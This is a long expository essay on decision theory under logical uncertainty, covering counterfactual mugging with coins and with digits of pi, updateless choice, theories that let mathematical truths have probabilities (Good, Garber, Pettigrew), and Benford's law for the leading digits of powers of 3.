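# Weighting counterfactual worlds when the odds depend on a mathematical fact

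## The question: a coin toss replaced by a mathematical fact

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In textbook cases the uncertainty is about the physical world, such as how a coin will land or whether it will rain. A person can also be uncertain about mathematics. Few people know offhand whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even, though the definition of pi determines the answer. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

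In a small family of decision problems, a mathematical fact replaces a coin toss. The best choice then depends on how much weight to give an impossible world in which that fact is different.

### Counterfactual mugging with a real coin

The game comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. A predictor (Omega, in most of the literature) forecasts people's choices reliably and never lies. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, it asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Today it comes to you, explains all this for the first time, and tells you that the coin landed tails. It will never come back, and paying has no other effect. Do you pay?

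Look at the game from before the toss. Someone who pays on tails can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Someone who would refuse to pay gets $0 whichever way the coin lands. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100, refusing costs nothing, and you could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. Nesov grants that paying seems absurd at this point.

If you had known of the game in advance, you could have solved the problem by signing a contract to give a third party $1,000 if you refused to pay, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the toss. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a random event happens in some branch of reality, so a payer might take comfort in a twin elsewhere who collects the $10,000. Nesov therefore also stipulates that the coin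 lands the same way in nearly all the branches.

Readers immediately disagreed about whether to pay. One argued that you would regret being someone who refuses if the coin had landed heads and the predictor told you it would have paid you $10,000 had it not foreseen your refusal. To be someone who pays, you have to pay when the coin lands tails. Another reader answered that the coin has already landed, so the even odds in this argument no longer apply. People's answers also depend on the wording. LessWrong's entry on the problem reports a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that most people say yes if the predictor is a regular part of the environment and often asks such questions.

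### Priors, policies and updateless choice

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Your credence in heads before the toss, 0.5, is your prior. On hearing "tails", you would ordinarily update your credence in heads to 0 and in tails to 1. If *p* is the weight on heads, being a payer has an expected value of 10,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive whenever *p* is greater than 1/101. Judged beforehand, even a coin that lands tails 98 times in 100 would favour paying. Updating reverses the advice because it lowers *p* all the way to 0.

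*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a policy as a map from observations to actions. An updateless chooser compares policies using the prior, picks the best one, and then takes the action it prescribes for the observation that arrives. In Nesov's game, the policy "pay if asked" is worth $4,950 and "refuse if asked" is worth nothing, so the updateless chooser pays after hearing "tails".

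The idea goes back to another forum post, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which the chooser is a computer program. Dai writes the game as a few lines of code that can run with either result of the toss. The chooser starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with $0 in the run where the predictor asks and $10,100 in the other. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. Dai weights each run by 0.5 and keeps those weights whatever the chooser sees. Paying therefore averages $5,050 and refusing $100, a difference equal to Nesov's $4,950. This first version compared single actions. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published the revision that compares whole policies in February 2010.

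Despite the name, an updateless chooser still uses evidence. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the chooser states a probability that the next ball is red and earns a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy, worked out before any draw, is to state the share of red among the balls that remain. After one red ball is drawn, that share is 4/9, which is also what someone who updates would say. The two methods agree here because the answer given after one sequence of draws affects the score only in that sequence. In counterfactual mugging they disagree, because what you would do on tails determines what you receive on heads.

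The conflict is therefore between judging ex ante, before one knows how the coin landed, and judging ex post, once one knows. The two most common decision theories both face it. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of either would refuse the predictor's request, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

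The same pattern can arise without a supernatural forecaster. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it. If the card is low, she has every reason to show it. But if she always shows low cards, not showing a card reveals that it is high. She can keep a high card secret only if she would also hide a low one, which leaves her worse off when the card is low. Demski and Garrabrant add that choosing this way makes sense only if one's earlier self could have foreseen every situation.

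That is a lot to ask, since the prior must then cover both which game one will meet and how the coin lands. A reader of Nesov's post illustrated this with a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse to pay the first. Let *q* be the probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first. Payers then expect $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and refusers expect $10,000 × *q*, so paying is the better policy only if *q* is below about one third. In Nesov's game, *q* is zero by stipulation.

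### The coin becomes a digit of pi

In September 2009 Nesov changed the game so that the predictor computes the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. The digit is 8, an even number, so the predictor asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would pay the $100 when the digit is even. A mathematical fact used this way is called a logical coin. Nesov thought the new game was essentially the same as the old one, and argued for this by imagining the predictor replacing the digit inside a program.

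For someone who has never looked up the digit, the arithmetic stays the same. Five of the ten digits are even, so one half seems the natural credence, and the policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950. Most people's credences seem to work like this. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for a digit of pi so far out that nobody knows it, and expects readers to give each of the ten values a probability of about 1/10. Yuan notes that they do so even though the normality of pi was an open problem at the time. Normality would mean that in the long run every digit, and every block of digits of a given length, turns up equally often. Even a proof of normality would not give the 1/10 probability, since it would imply nothing about any single digit.

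Replacing the coin toss with a mathematical fact changes the status of the other outcome. People can picture a coin landing the other way, but a world with different mathematical facts is hard to imagine. LessWrong's entry on logical uncertainty draws this distinction, while granting that the coin's other result also had no chance, given the exact air currents and the muscles of the hand. One can imagine a different flick of the thumb changing the toss, but no similar change would make the 10,000th digit of pi odd while pi stayed pi.

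Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit can also be worked out by reasoning alone, given enough time. Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, builds this into the problem. You cannot compute the digit when you choose your policy, but you can by the time the predictor asks for the money. You may then have a proof that the digit is even, so paying looks like giving up money because of a necessary truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev still found an argument for paying, based on the principle that you should do what you would have committed to in advance.

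A tossed coin also has an obvious moment at which to take the prior, just before the toss, but a digit of pi does not. The forum contributor MBlume had already met this difficulty with a physical object in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), where an urn contains one marble, red or blue. The predictor pays 1,000 units of value if the marble is red and asks for 1,000 if it is blue, on the same terms as before. Because the stakes are equal, the break-even credence is one half, and a small difference in the prior can decide whether to pay. But suppose your credence has risen and fallen for years, while other people ran a prediction market on the colour, in which the price of a bet serves as a probability. MBlume leaves open which of these numbers to use in the calculation. The problem is worse for pi, because the only "before" is somebody's state of ignorance, and people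 have been ignorant of different things at different times.

### Three meanings of a fair prior

"Fair" described the coin in the original game, but with a logical coin it has to describe the prior. Writers on these problems have set three different requirements for a fair prior.

A prior is calibrated if about half of the statements to which it gives probability 0.5 are true, about a tenth of those to which it gives 0.1, and likewise for other probabilities. For example, if a prior gives 0.5 to "this digit is even" for each of the first million digits of pi, about 500,000 of those statements will be true. In the discussion under Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), one participant defends paying on the grounds that about half of logical coins fall heads, so a payer does well over the whole run of such games.

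Dai's own problem concerns impartiality between the parties to a deal. One agent wants only paperclips, another only staples, and the predictor has used the millionth digit of pi to decide which of them controls the universe. The digit is odd, so the paperclip agent controls a universe that can yield either 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. Had the digit been even, the staples agent would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that the two of them would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. With equal weights on odd and even, the swap would have raised each agent's expected output of its favourite object from 0.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> to 0.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A prior of one half treats the two agents alike, while a prior of 1 on "odd" is perfectly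 accurate but leaves the staples agent with nothing to offer. Dai does not settle whether the paperclip agent should honour the bargain, and worries about where the reasoning would stop, since one could also ask what deal the agent would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

Neither property helps against a predictor that chooses its question. The 10,000th digit of pi is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so a predictor that collects on even digits and wants your $100 will ask about the 10,000th. Your credence of one half was calibrated over digits in general, but this predictor will ask you only about even ones. A prior is safe against a chosen question if nobody can profit at your expense by choosing which fact to ask about.

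Readers of both Dai and Slepnev noticed this gap, and some proposed to close it by having the predictor toss a real coin, for instance to decide whether it will check for an odd digit or an even one. This works whatever the digit is, but only because it brings back a physical coin. Another exchange under Slepnev's post uses no coin. One participant imagines a predictor that pays if the 10<sup>10</sup>th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and that took those three numbers from facts about fingers and the alphabet. Another replies that they would assign the event probability 0.3 if they could verify where the numbers came from. The safety then comes from knowing how the predictor chose its question, which a prior over digits alone does not include.

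### Credence and chance

So far, the figure 0.5 has meant two different things. A coin about to be tossed has a one-half chance of landing heads, since coins like it land heads about half the time, whatever anyone believes. The 10,000th digit of pi is already fixed as even, so a credence of one half that it is even reflects a person's lack of knowledge rather than a chance of this kind.

A mathematical fact can nevertheless fix a chance. Suppose an engineer builds a lamp that flashes either red or green. If a certain digit of pi is even, each flash has a chance of 0.25 of being red; if the digit is odd, the chance is 0.75. Someone who gives each parity a credence of 0.5 should expect a red flash with credence

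0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5,

the same number as for a fair coin. Two flashes show the difference. Two fair coins both land heads with probability 0.25, but the credence that the lamp flashes red twice is 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.75² = 0.3125, since a first red flash is evidence that the digit is odd. And when somebody finally works out that the digit is even, their credence about the parity goes to 1, while each flash still has a 0.25 chance of being red.

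Deciding whether to pay over a logical coin requires answering several questions in order. The first is whether a mathematical fact can have a probability other than 0 or 1. Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs, and such a reasoner would never be in doubt about pi. If the fact can have such a probability, the next questions are what number to assign, by what method, and whether that number should still weight the two worlds once the reasoner knows the answer. The last question is what the impossible world contains. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what you would do if it were even, and classical logic doesn't help because anything follows from a false statement. A joke on LessWrong applies this to a naive gambler: whichever parity is false implies that you win $1 billion,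 so at a credence of one half any bet on the digit should be worth at least $500 million.

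## Why ordinary probability theory gives a mathematical truth probability one

Textbooks usually attach probabilities to events. A question about a digit of pi needs the version of the theory that attaches them to sentences, which Yuan states in three axioms. Any sentence that is true by logic alone, such as "the digit is odd or it is not odd", has probability 1. Logically equivalent sentences have equal probability. And for any two sentences A and B,

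P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

An assignment of probabilities that obeys all three axioms is coherent.

Logical omniscience follows from the probability axioms. Suppose A implies B. Then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so the two have equal probability. The third axiom, with the letters swapped, gives P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A). A consequence is therefore never less probable than the sentence that implies it. Now let B be any theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual system of arithmetic. The system has infinitely many axioms, but a proof of B uses only finitely many, so "and" can join those into a single sentence A. If you are certain of each axiom, A has probability 1, and so does B.

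The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and a long but routine calculation proves this from the axioms of arithmetic. Anyone who is certain of the axioms must then give "the digit is even" probability 1 and "the digit is odd" probability 0. Someone who gives "odd" probability 0.5 can be coherent only by doubting the axioms too. The axioms imply "even", so they can be no more probable than "even". Their probability would therefore have to be 0.5 or lower, and few people who are unsure about a digit of pi doubt arithmetic that much.

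### Uncertainty about models

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. According to a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, an assignment of probabilities to sentences that gives every axiom probability 1 is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over the theory's models. The probability of a sentence is then the probability that it is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution.

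Peano arithmetic has many models. The ordinary whole numbers are one, and others contain additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Some sentences are true in some models and false in others, so the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is one such sentence. A coherent reasoner can give it probability 0.9 by putting weight 0.1 on models where it is false, and can drop those models after coming to accept the sentence. By contrast, the axioms prove that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8, so it is 8 in every model, and no distribution over models can give "odd" any weight.

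Choosing a more open-minded prior does not help. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) studies priors that give a probability above zero to every sentence that is true in at least one model, because no evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero. Once the axioms are in place, "odd" is true in no model, so these priors still give it probability zero.

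Another natural requirement removes some of the uncertainty about undecidable sentences too. Hutter and colleagues discuss a condition, also named after Gaifman, that makes the probability of "every number has this property" the limit of the probabilities that longer and longer finite lists of numbers all have it. The consistency of Peano arithmetic amounts to the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. For each ordinary number, a calculation shows that it does not encode such a proof, so each case has probability 1, and the condition then gives the general claim probability 1. Hutter and colleagues note that the condition is incompatible with giving every satisfiable sentence a probability above zero.

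### The sure-loss argument

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) sets out a standard betting argument that credences should obey these axioms. If your credence in a sentence is *p*, you should be willing to pay any amount below *p* × $10 for a bet that pays $10 if the sentence is true. On this argument, credences are irrational if they commit you to bets that together lose money in every possible world. With a credence of 0.5 in "odd", you would pay $4.90 for a bet on it. The digit is not odd in any logically possible world, so you would lose $4.90 in all of them. A similar argument uses accuracy instead of money, since a credence of 0 in "odd" is closer to the truth than 0.5 in every logically possible world.

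A more familiar mistake is to have a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and also 0.6 in no rain. A bookmaker who knows nothing about the weather can then sell you a $10 bet on each for $5.90, collect $11.80 and pay out $10 whatever happens. But if you give each parity of the digit 0.5, a bookmaker who is as ignorant as you are cannot tell which bet to sell you. One who has computed the digit can take your money, but so can one who has peeked at a tossed coin, and losing to that person would not show that 0.5 was an irrational credence for the coin.

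A defender of the argument can reply that the cases differ because you could have computed the digit yourself. That is reasonable for the 10,000th digit, which a computer produces almost at once. But nobody has the computing power to find the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit, Yuan's example, in a reasonable time, so the reply amounts to blaming people for not doing what no one can do. For digits in between, the calculation is possible but costs something. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this cost as a problem for his own theory in 1967. Someone who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

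### Doubting what one has not yet worked out

The statistician I. J. Good (1950) had already described this difficulty in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, using the statement that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. Good's theory made its probability either 0 or 1, although 1/10 was the natural answer "at any rate for betting purposes". Good suggested weakening the axiom about equivalent sentences, so that two sentences must have the same probability only if you have seen that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 when you have proved it, and a contradictory set of judgments becomes unreasonable only when you discover the contradiction.

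Good wanted the change for practical reasons. Applied mathematicians often stop calculating a sequence when three successive terms lie close together, and assume that the limit is nearby. Chess players also rely on unproved claims that seem very likely. Good thought that the rest of the theory would stay more or less the same, but did not work out how you should change your other credences when you see a new equivalence.

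The philosopher Daniel Garber needed to answer this question to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for a new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, and conditioning on something you are already certain of changes nothing, so the oddity itself could not have raised Einstein's confidence. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answers that Einstein learned the logical fact that the theory entailed the known orbit. A model of this learning must allow a reasoner to have a credence between 0 and 1 in "the theory entails the evidence".

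Garber does this with a small language, built for the problem at hand, that treats "A entails B" as an unanalysed unit like "it is raining". The possible states of the world are all the ways of marking such units true or false. In some of them "A entails B" is false, so betting against it is no longer a sure loss. To make the unit behave like entailment, Garber adds one rule, that B must be true whenever A and "A entails B" are both true. Garber proves that, apart from one trivial kind of case, the reasoner can still be uncertain about every entailment. In Garber's numerical example, you are certain of the evidence and have a credence of 0.4 in the theory, 0.4 in the entailment, and 0.3 in both together. Learning the entailment raises your credence in the theory from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

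Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this kind can solve the puzzle about old evidence. That dispute is about what supports a scientific theory, and it does not affect Garber's more modest mathematical result that a coherent reasoner can be unsure of an entailment, provided the language does not spell out the entailment's inner structure.

### Why a false parity is not worth a fortune

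Garber's rule also helps with the naive gambler, who values any bet on the digit at $500 million or more. The gambler reasons that the false parity implies everything, including a $1 billion win, and assumes that a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it.

That assumption is correct in the ordinary theory, but it rules out a credence of 0.5 in the false parity. If "odd" is the false parity, it also implies that 0 = 1, which has probability 0, so "odd" must have probability 0 too. The gambler has combined a rule for logically omniscient reasoners with a credence that such reasoners cannot have.

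In a theory that allows the credence of 0.5, the gambler may try again: "I don't know which parity is false, but I know that the false one entails that I win." By Garber's rule, an entailment yields a win only in states where the parity is true. But the gambler's only reason for thinking that a parity entails a win is that the parity might be false. The true parity is a theorem of arithmetic and entails nothing about whether the gambler wins. The gambler should therefore give zero credence to "the digit is odd, and its being odd entails that I win", and to the matching claim about "even", so neither claim adds to the value of a bet.

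If the gambler goes further and derives both "I win" and "I don't win" from "odd", another of Garber's results applies. A statement that you know to have contradictory consequences gets probability 0. So discovering that "odd" implies both amounts to discovering that the digit is not odd.

### Worlds you have not ruled out

The philosopher Ian Hacking had taken a more general approach in 1967, the year of Savage's complaint. The sure-loss argument condemns bets that lose in every possible world, and Hacking asked which worlds should count. His answer, which Pettigrew develops, is the worlds that are personally possible for you, meaning those you have not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity.

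Pettigrew reaches this by widening, step by step, the set of worlds in which options are compared. It would be absurd to call a choice irrational just because another option would in fact have turned out better. Nor is a choice irrational just because another option is better in every metaphysically possible world. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so no such world contains one without the other, but someone who doesn't know this can sensibly bet as if they were two people. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat logic differently. If you have not worked out the digit, a world in which it is odd is still open to you, and a bet on "odd" wins there.

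The resulting norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism, requires your credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in your personally possible worlds, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A credence of 0.5 in "odd" puts half the weight on worlds where the digit is odd. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences avoid a sure loss over a given set of worlds exactly when they are such an average.

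The familiar laws of probability return as you learn more logic. Suppose a sentence C means "A or B", but you have not noticed. All eight ways of making A, B and C true or false are then personally possible worlds for you, and you may have any credences in the three sentences, even a lower credence in C than in A. When you notice what C means, four of the eight worlds drop out, and your credence in C must be at least as high as your credence in A or in B, and no higher than their sum. If you then learn that A and B cannot both be true, another world drops out, and your credence in C must equal the sum.

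Pettigrew goes beyond Hacking, who dealt mainly with credences at a single time, by giving a rule for learning, called Superconditionalization. You first find weights on your personally possible worlds that reproduce your present credences. When you rule out some worlds, you delete their weights and scale up the rest so they add up to 1 again. If you already had a credence in the sentence you learned, this is ordinary conditioning. The rule also covers cases such as noticing that C means "A or B", where you may never have considered a sentence that expresses what you learned.

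Suppose you already know what "A or B" means, and your credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". You are about to fill in a truth table that will tell you whether A and B are both true. In Pettigrew's example, the weights change as follows if the answer is no:

| World | Weight before | Weight after learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
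| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Your new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". If your plan for responding to the lesson fits no such weighting, a bookmaker can offer you bets before and after the lesson that together lose you money in every personally possible world.

In this example your credences determine the weights, but often they do not. Before you notice that C means "A or B", for instance, your credence in each of A, B and C might be 0.5. If you had put half the weight on the world where all three are true and half on the world where all three are false, noticing what C means would leave your credence in C at 0.5. If you had spread the weight equally over all eight worlds, your credence in C would rise to 0.75. Both updates obey the rule, so two people with the same credences can learn the same logical fact and properly end up disagreeing.

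### Omniscience in a smaller form, and laziness

Some critics think the original problem returns in a smaller form. A sentence might be true in all your personally possible worlds without your noticing, and the norm would still require you to be certain of it. Pettigrew replies that this cannot happen, because only your own mental activity rules out a world, and you cannot rule one out without realising it.

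The reply works only on a narrow view of ruling out a world, on which accepting a rule doesn't by itself rule out every world that breaks it. Somebody who knows the definition of pi and accepts the rules of arithmetic has accepted everything needed to exclude an odd digit. If that acceptance alone ruled out every world with an odd digit, the norm would require certainty that the digit is even before any calculation. Pettigrew clearly intends the narrow view, and allows that you might not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. But Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how reasoning rules worlds out, and whether you may doubt a digit depends on how it does.

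Another worry is that if you need to be certain only of what you have worked out, you could avoid all criticism by never working anything out. Pettigrew answers this with a theorem that Good published in 1967, which compares the expected value of deciding now with that of deciding after learning something. Suppose you will win $10 for correctly naming the parity of a digit. Guessing has an expected value of $5 and calculating the answer gets you $10, so you should calculate if it costs you less than $5, and you can be blamed if you don't.

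This approach answers much of Savage's complaint, because the comparison now counts the effort of thinking along with an option's other drawbacks. It still leaves out the thought needed to decide whether to calculate. The approach also explains why we can criticize a logic lecturer, but not a first-year student, for doubting a basic law. An ideal reasoner who could calculate instantly and without effort would have no excuse for ignorance of logic, and Pettigrew accepts that such a reasoner must be logically omniscient.

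### What a weaker theory gives up

Someone who wants to keep a credence of 0.5 in "odd" has to give up the axiom that equivalent sentences have equal probability, at least for equivalences nobody has noticed. Theories differ in how much else they give up. Suppose a student is halfway through the truth table for "if (if (if *p* then *q*) then *p*) then *p*", which is true whatever *p* and *q* are. Under Garber's theory, the student must already be certain of it, because it is a truth of the small language's own logic. Under Pettigrew's, the student may doubt it until they fill in the last row.

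Some statisticians prefer to keep the ordinary axioms as the standard and measure how far people fall short. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) take up Savage's challenge, which they describe as representing uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing. They propose using rates of incoherence, which compare the size of a guaranteed loss with the stakes. On this view, a credence of 0.5 in "odd" is still a fault, but its size can be measured, and more calculation can reduce it.

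The theories that permit the credence outright keep much of ordinary probability theory. Probabilities still add up in the usual way wherever you recognise how sentences are related, conditioning still works, and no bookmaker who knows only what you know can guarantee a profit from you. You can also still compute expected values. Pettigrew requires only that an impossible world make each sentence you are considering true or false, so it can contain both an odd digit and a $10,000 payment from the predictor.

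Garber's and Pettigrew's conditions are so permissive that they don't single out any particular probability for a digit you have not computed. A credence of 0.99 in "odd" satisfies them as well as 0.5 does. Good's probability of 1/10 for the millionth digit of pi therefore needs further support, from what one knows about digits or from a stronger condition on betting, such as the one behind logical induction. Logical induction is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them as proofs come in.

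## What probability the leading digit of a large power should get

The possible leading digits of a large power of 3, such as 3<sup>1,000,000</sup>, should be weighted by how often each one begins a power of 3. About 30% of the powers of 3 begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, and a short proof gives the exact frequencies. Giving each of the nine candidates a weight of 1/9 (a leading digit is never 0) would therefore be a mistake, even though few people know the digit offhand. For a late digit of pi, equal weights for the ten possible digits are the natural choice, and nobody knows a reason to do otherwise.

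### Why so many powers of 3 begin with 1

The ninth power of 3 is 19,683, or 1.9683 × 10<sup>4</sup>. Its leading digit depends only on the factor 1.9683, which logarithms separate from the power of 10. All logarithms here are to base 10, so log 3 is the exponent that turns 10 into 3, about 0.4771. The logarithm of 3<sup>9</sup> is 9 × log 3, or about 4.294. The whole part, 4, is the exponent of 10, and the fractional part, 0.294, gives the factor, since 10<sup>0.294</sup> is about 1.968.

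So 3<sup>*n*</sup> begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of *n* × log 3 is less than log 2, which is about 0.301. It begins with 2 when the fractional part is at least log 2 but less than log 3, and so on. Each digit *d* has a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, and the length of that stretch is

log(*d* + 1) − log *d* = log(1 + 1/*d*).

The other half of the proof is that the fractional parts spread evenly over the interval. The fractional part works like the position of a clock hand on a dial with a circumference of 1. Each time *n* goes up by one, the hand moves forward by 0.4771. It never returns to exactly the same place, because log 3 is irrational. If log 3 were a fraction *a*/*b*, then 3<sup>*b*</sup> would equal 10<sup>*a*</sup>, and an odd number would equal an even one. But the hand does come close to where it was. For example, 3<sup>21</sup> is 10,460,353,203, slightly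 more than 10<sup>10</sup>, so 21 moves leave the hand only about 0.0195 further on. Counting only every 21st power, the hand goes round the dial in about 51 equal steps, and 15 or 16 of them, about 30%, land in the stretch for digit 1. This matches the length of the stretch. Other near-returns give smaller steps and a closer match.

A theorem of Hermann Weyl makes this exact. For the multiples of any irrational number, the share of fractional parts that land in a given interval between 0 and 1 approaches the interval's length. So in the long run, a share log(1 + 1/*d*) of the powers of 3 begin with the digit *d*. This pattern is Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, who observed it in many collections of data in 1938. According to *Recurrence Relations and Benford's Law* (2019), a sequence follows the law if and only if the fractional parts of its logarithms spread evenly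 in this way.

Cai, Faust and colleagues (2019), in *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics*, counted the leading digits of the first billion powers of 3:

| Leading digit | Frequency under Benford's law | Count in the first billion powers of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 301,029,995 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 176,091,259 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 124,938,737 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 96,910,012 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 79,181,247 |
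| 6 | 6.7% | 66,946,787 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 57,991,952 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 51,152,520 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 45,757,491 |

The largest gap between a count and the law's prediction is about 5. The same number of throws of a nine-sided die weighted to match the law would normally give gaps of around 10,000.

The leading digit is odd about 60.9% of the time, rather than half. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging collects when the leading digit of some power of 3 is odd and rewards payers when it is even. The policy of paying is then worth about $3,850, compared with $4,950 at even odds. Paying is still the better policy because the reward is much larger than the payment. But in MBlume's version, with 1,000 units at stake on each side, a payer would lose about 218 units on average.

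### Huge numbers whose leading digit is easy to find

3<sup>1,000,000</sup> has 477,122 digits, but finding the first one takes a single multiplication. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives log 3 as 0.47712125471966. Multiplying by a million gives about 477,121.2547. The fractional part, 0.2547, is less than log 2 (about 0.301), so the leading digit is 1.

The same method works for far larger exponents. The number 3<sup>7,625,597,484,987</sup> has more than 3.6 trillion digits, and OEIS's *Decimal expansion of 3^(3^(3^3)) = 3^^4* gives the first hundred or so, starting with 1258. To find the leading digit, you usually need log 3 to only a few more decimal places than the exponent has digits.

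The exception is when the fractional part is so close to a boundary, such as log 2, that a small rounding error could change the answer. Hirvensalo, Karhumäki and Rabinovich (2010), in *Computing partial information out of intractable*, dealt with this difficulty for powers of 2 written in base 3, using Alan Baker's results that limit how close such a quantity can come to a boundary without reaching it. The number of steps therefore grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits in the exponent. The blog post *More on Testing Dyson's Conjecture* (2014) notes that the proof covers only the top two digits and odd bases, though its writers expected the method to extend further.

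A leading digit is harder to find when the exponent is longer, and repeated exponentiation produces long exponents very quickly. 3<sup>3</sup> is 27, and 3<sup>27</sup> is 7,625,597,484,987. Using that as the exponent gives the number with 3.6 trillion digits. For the next number in the series, the exponent itself has 3.6 trillion digits, so finding the leading digit requires log 3 to more than 3.6 trillion places. *Initial digit of the decimal expansion of the tetration 3^^n* (Ripà, May 2026) describes that digit as out of computational reach. For the number after that, the exponent is too long for anyone to write down.

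Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, consider a number much further along, 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding it, though nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible.

### A bet that depends on the prior

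Suppose someone offers you a bet on a large power of 3 whose leading digit you have not worked out. You lose $100 if the digit is 1 and gain $40 if it is anything else. If your credence in 1 is *p*, the expected value in dollars is

40(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 40 − 140*p*,

so you should accept if *p* is below 2/7, or about 0.286. With equal weights, *p* is 1/9 and the bet is worth about +$24. With Benford's weights, *p* is 0.301 and the bet is worth about −$2.

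According to counts by Cai and colleagues, someone who took this bet on each of the first billion powers of 3 would lose a total of $2,144,199,300, or about $2.14 per bet. Using equal weights, they would have expected to gain more than $24 billion.

Garber's and Pettigrew's conditions allow either set of weights. The usual argument for equal weights is symmetry: you should treat possibilities alike if you know no reason to favour one over another. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives an example in which this seems right. If all you know about the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is that it is odd, you would naturally give 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 a probability of 1/5 each. Leading digits lack this symmetry. A growing number that has just reached 1,000 has to double before its leading digit becomes 2, but one that has just reached 9,000 needs to grow by only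 a ninth before its leading digit goes back to 1. Anyone who notices this has a reason to favour low digits, even without knowing the exact law.

### From many exponents to one

Benford's law describes how often each leading digit occurs in a long sequence of numbers, but the bet is about one number, whose leading digit either is 1 or isn't. Using the frequency as a credence about that single case requires a justification.

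MacFie argues that a single mathematical question has no meaningful probability of its own, because the best probability to assign is the truth, 0 or 1. A credence can be better or worse only as the output of a method for answering a whole set of questions. But each question belongs to many sets, and MacFie counts the choice among them as one source of subjectivity. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

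A very broad class may have no definite frequency. One ninth of the whole numbers up to 999 begin with 1, but about five ninths of those up to 1,999 do. *Benford's Law, Values of L-functions and the 3x+1 Problem* notes that the share keeps swinging between these values however far one counts. *Towards A Better Understanding The Leading Digits Phenomena* averages the share over every stopping point from 1 to 99,999, with equal weight on each, and gets 24.1%. That would be low enough to make the bet attractive, but a different average, which gives more weight to small numbers, restores the Benford value.

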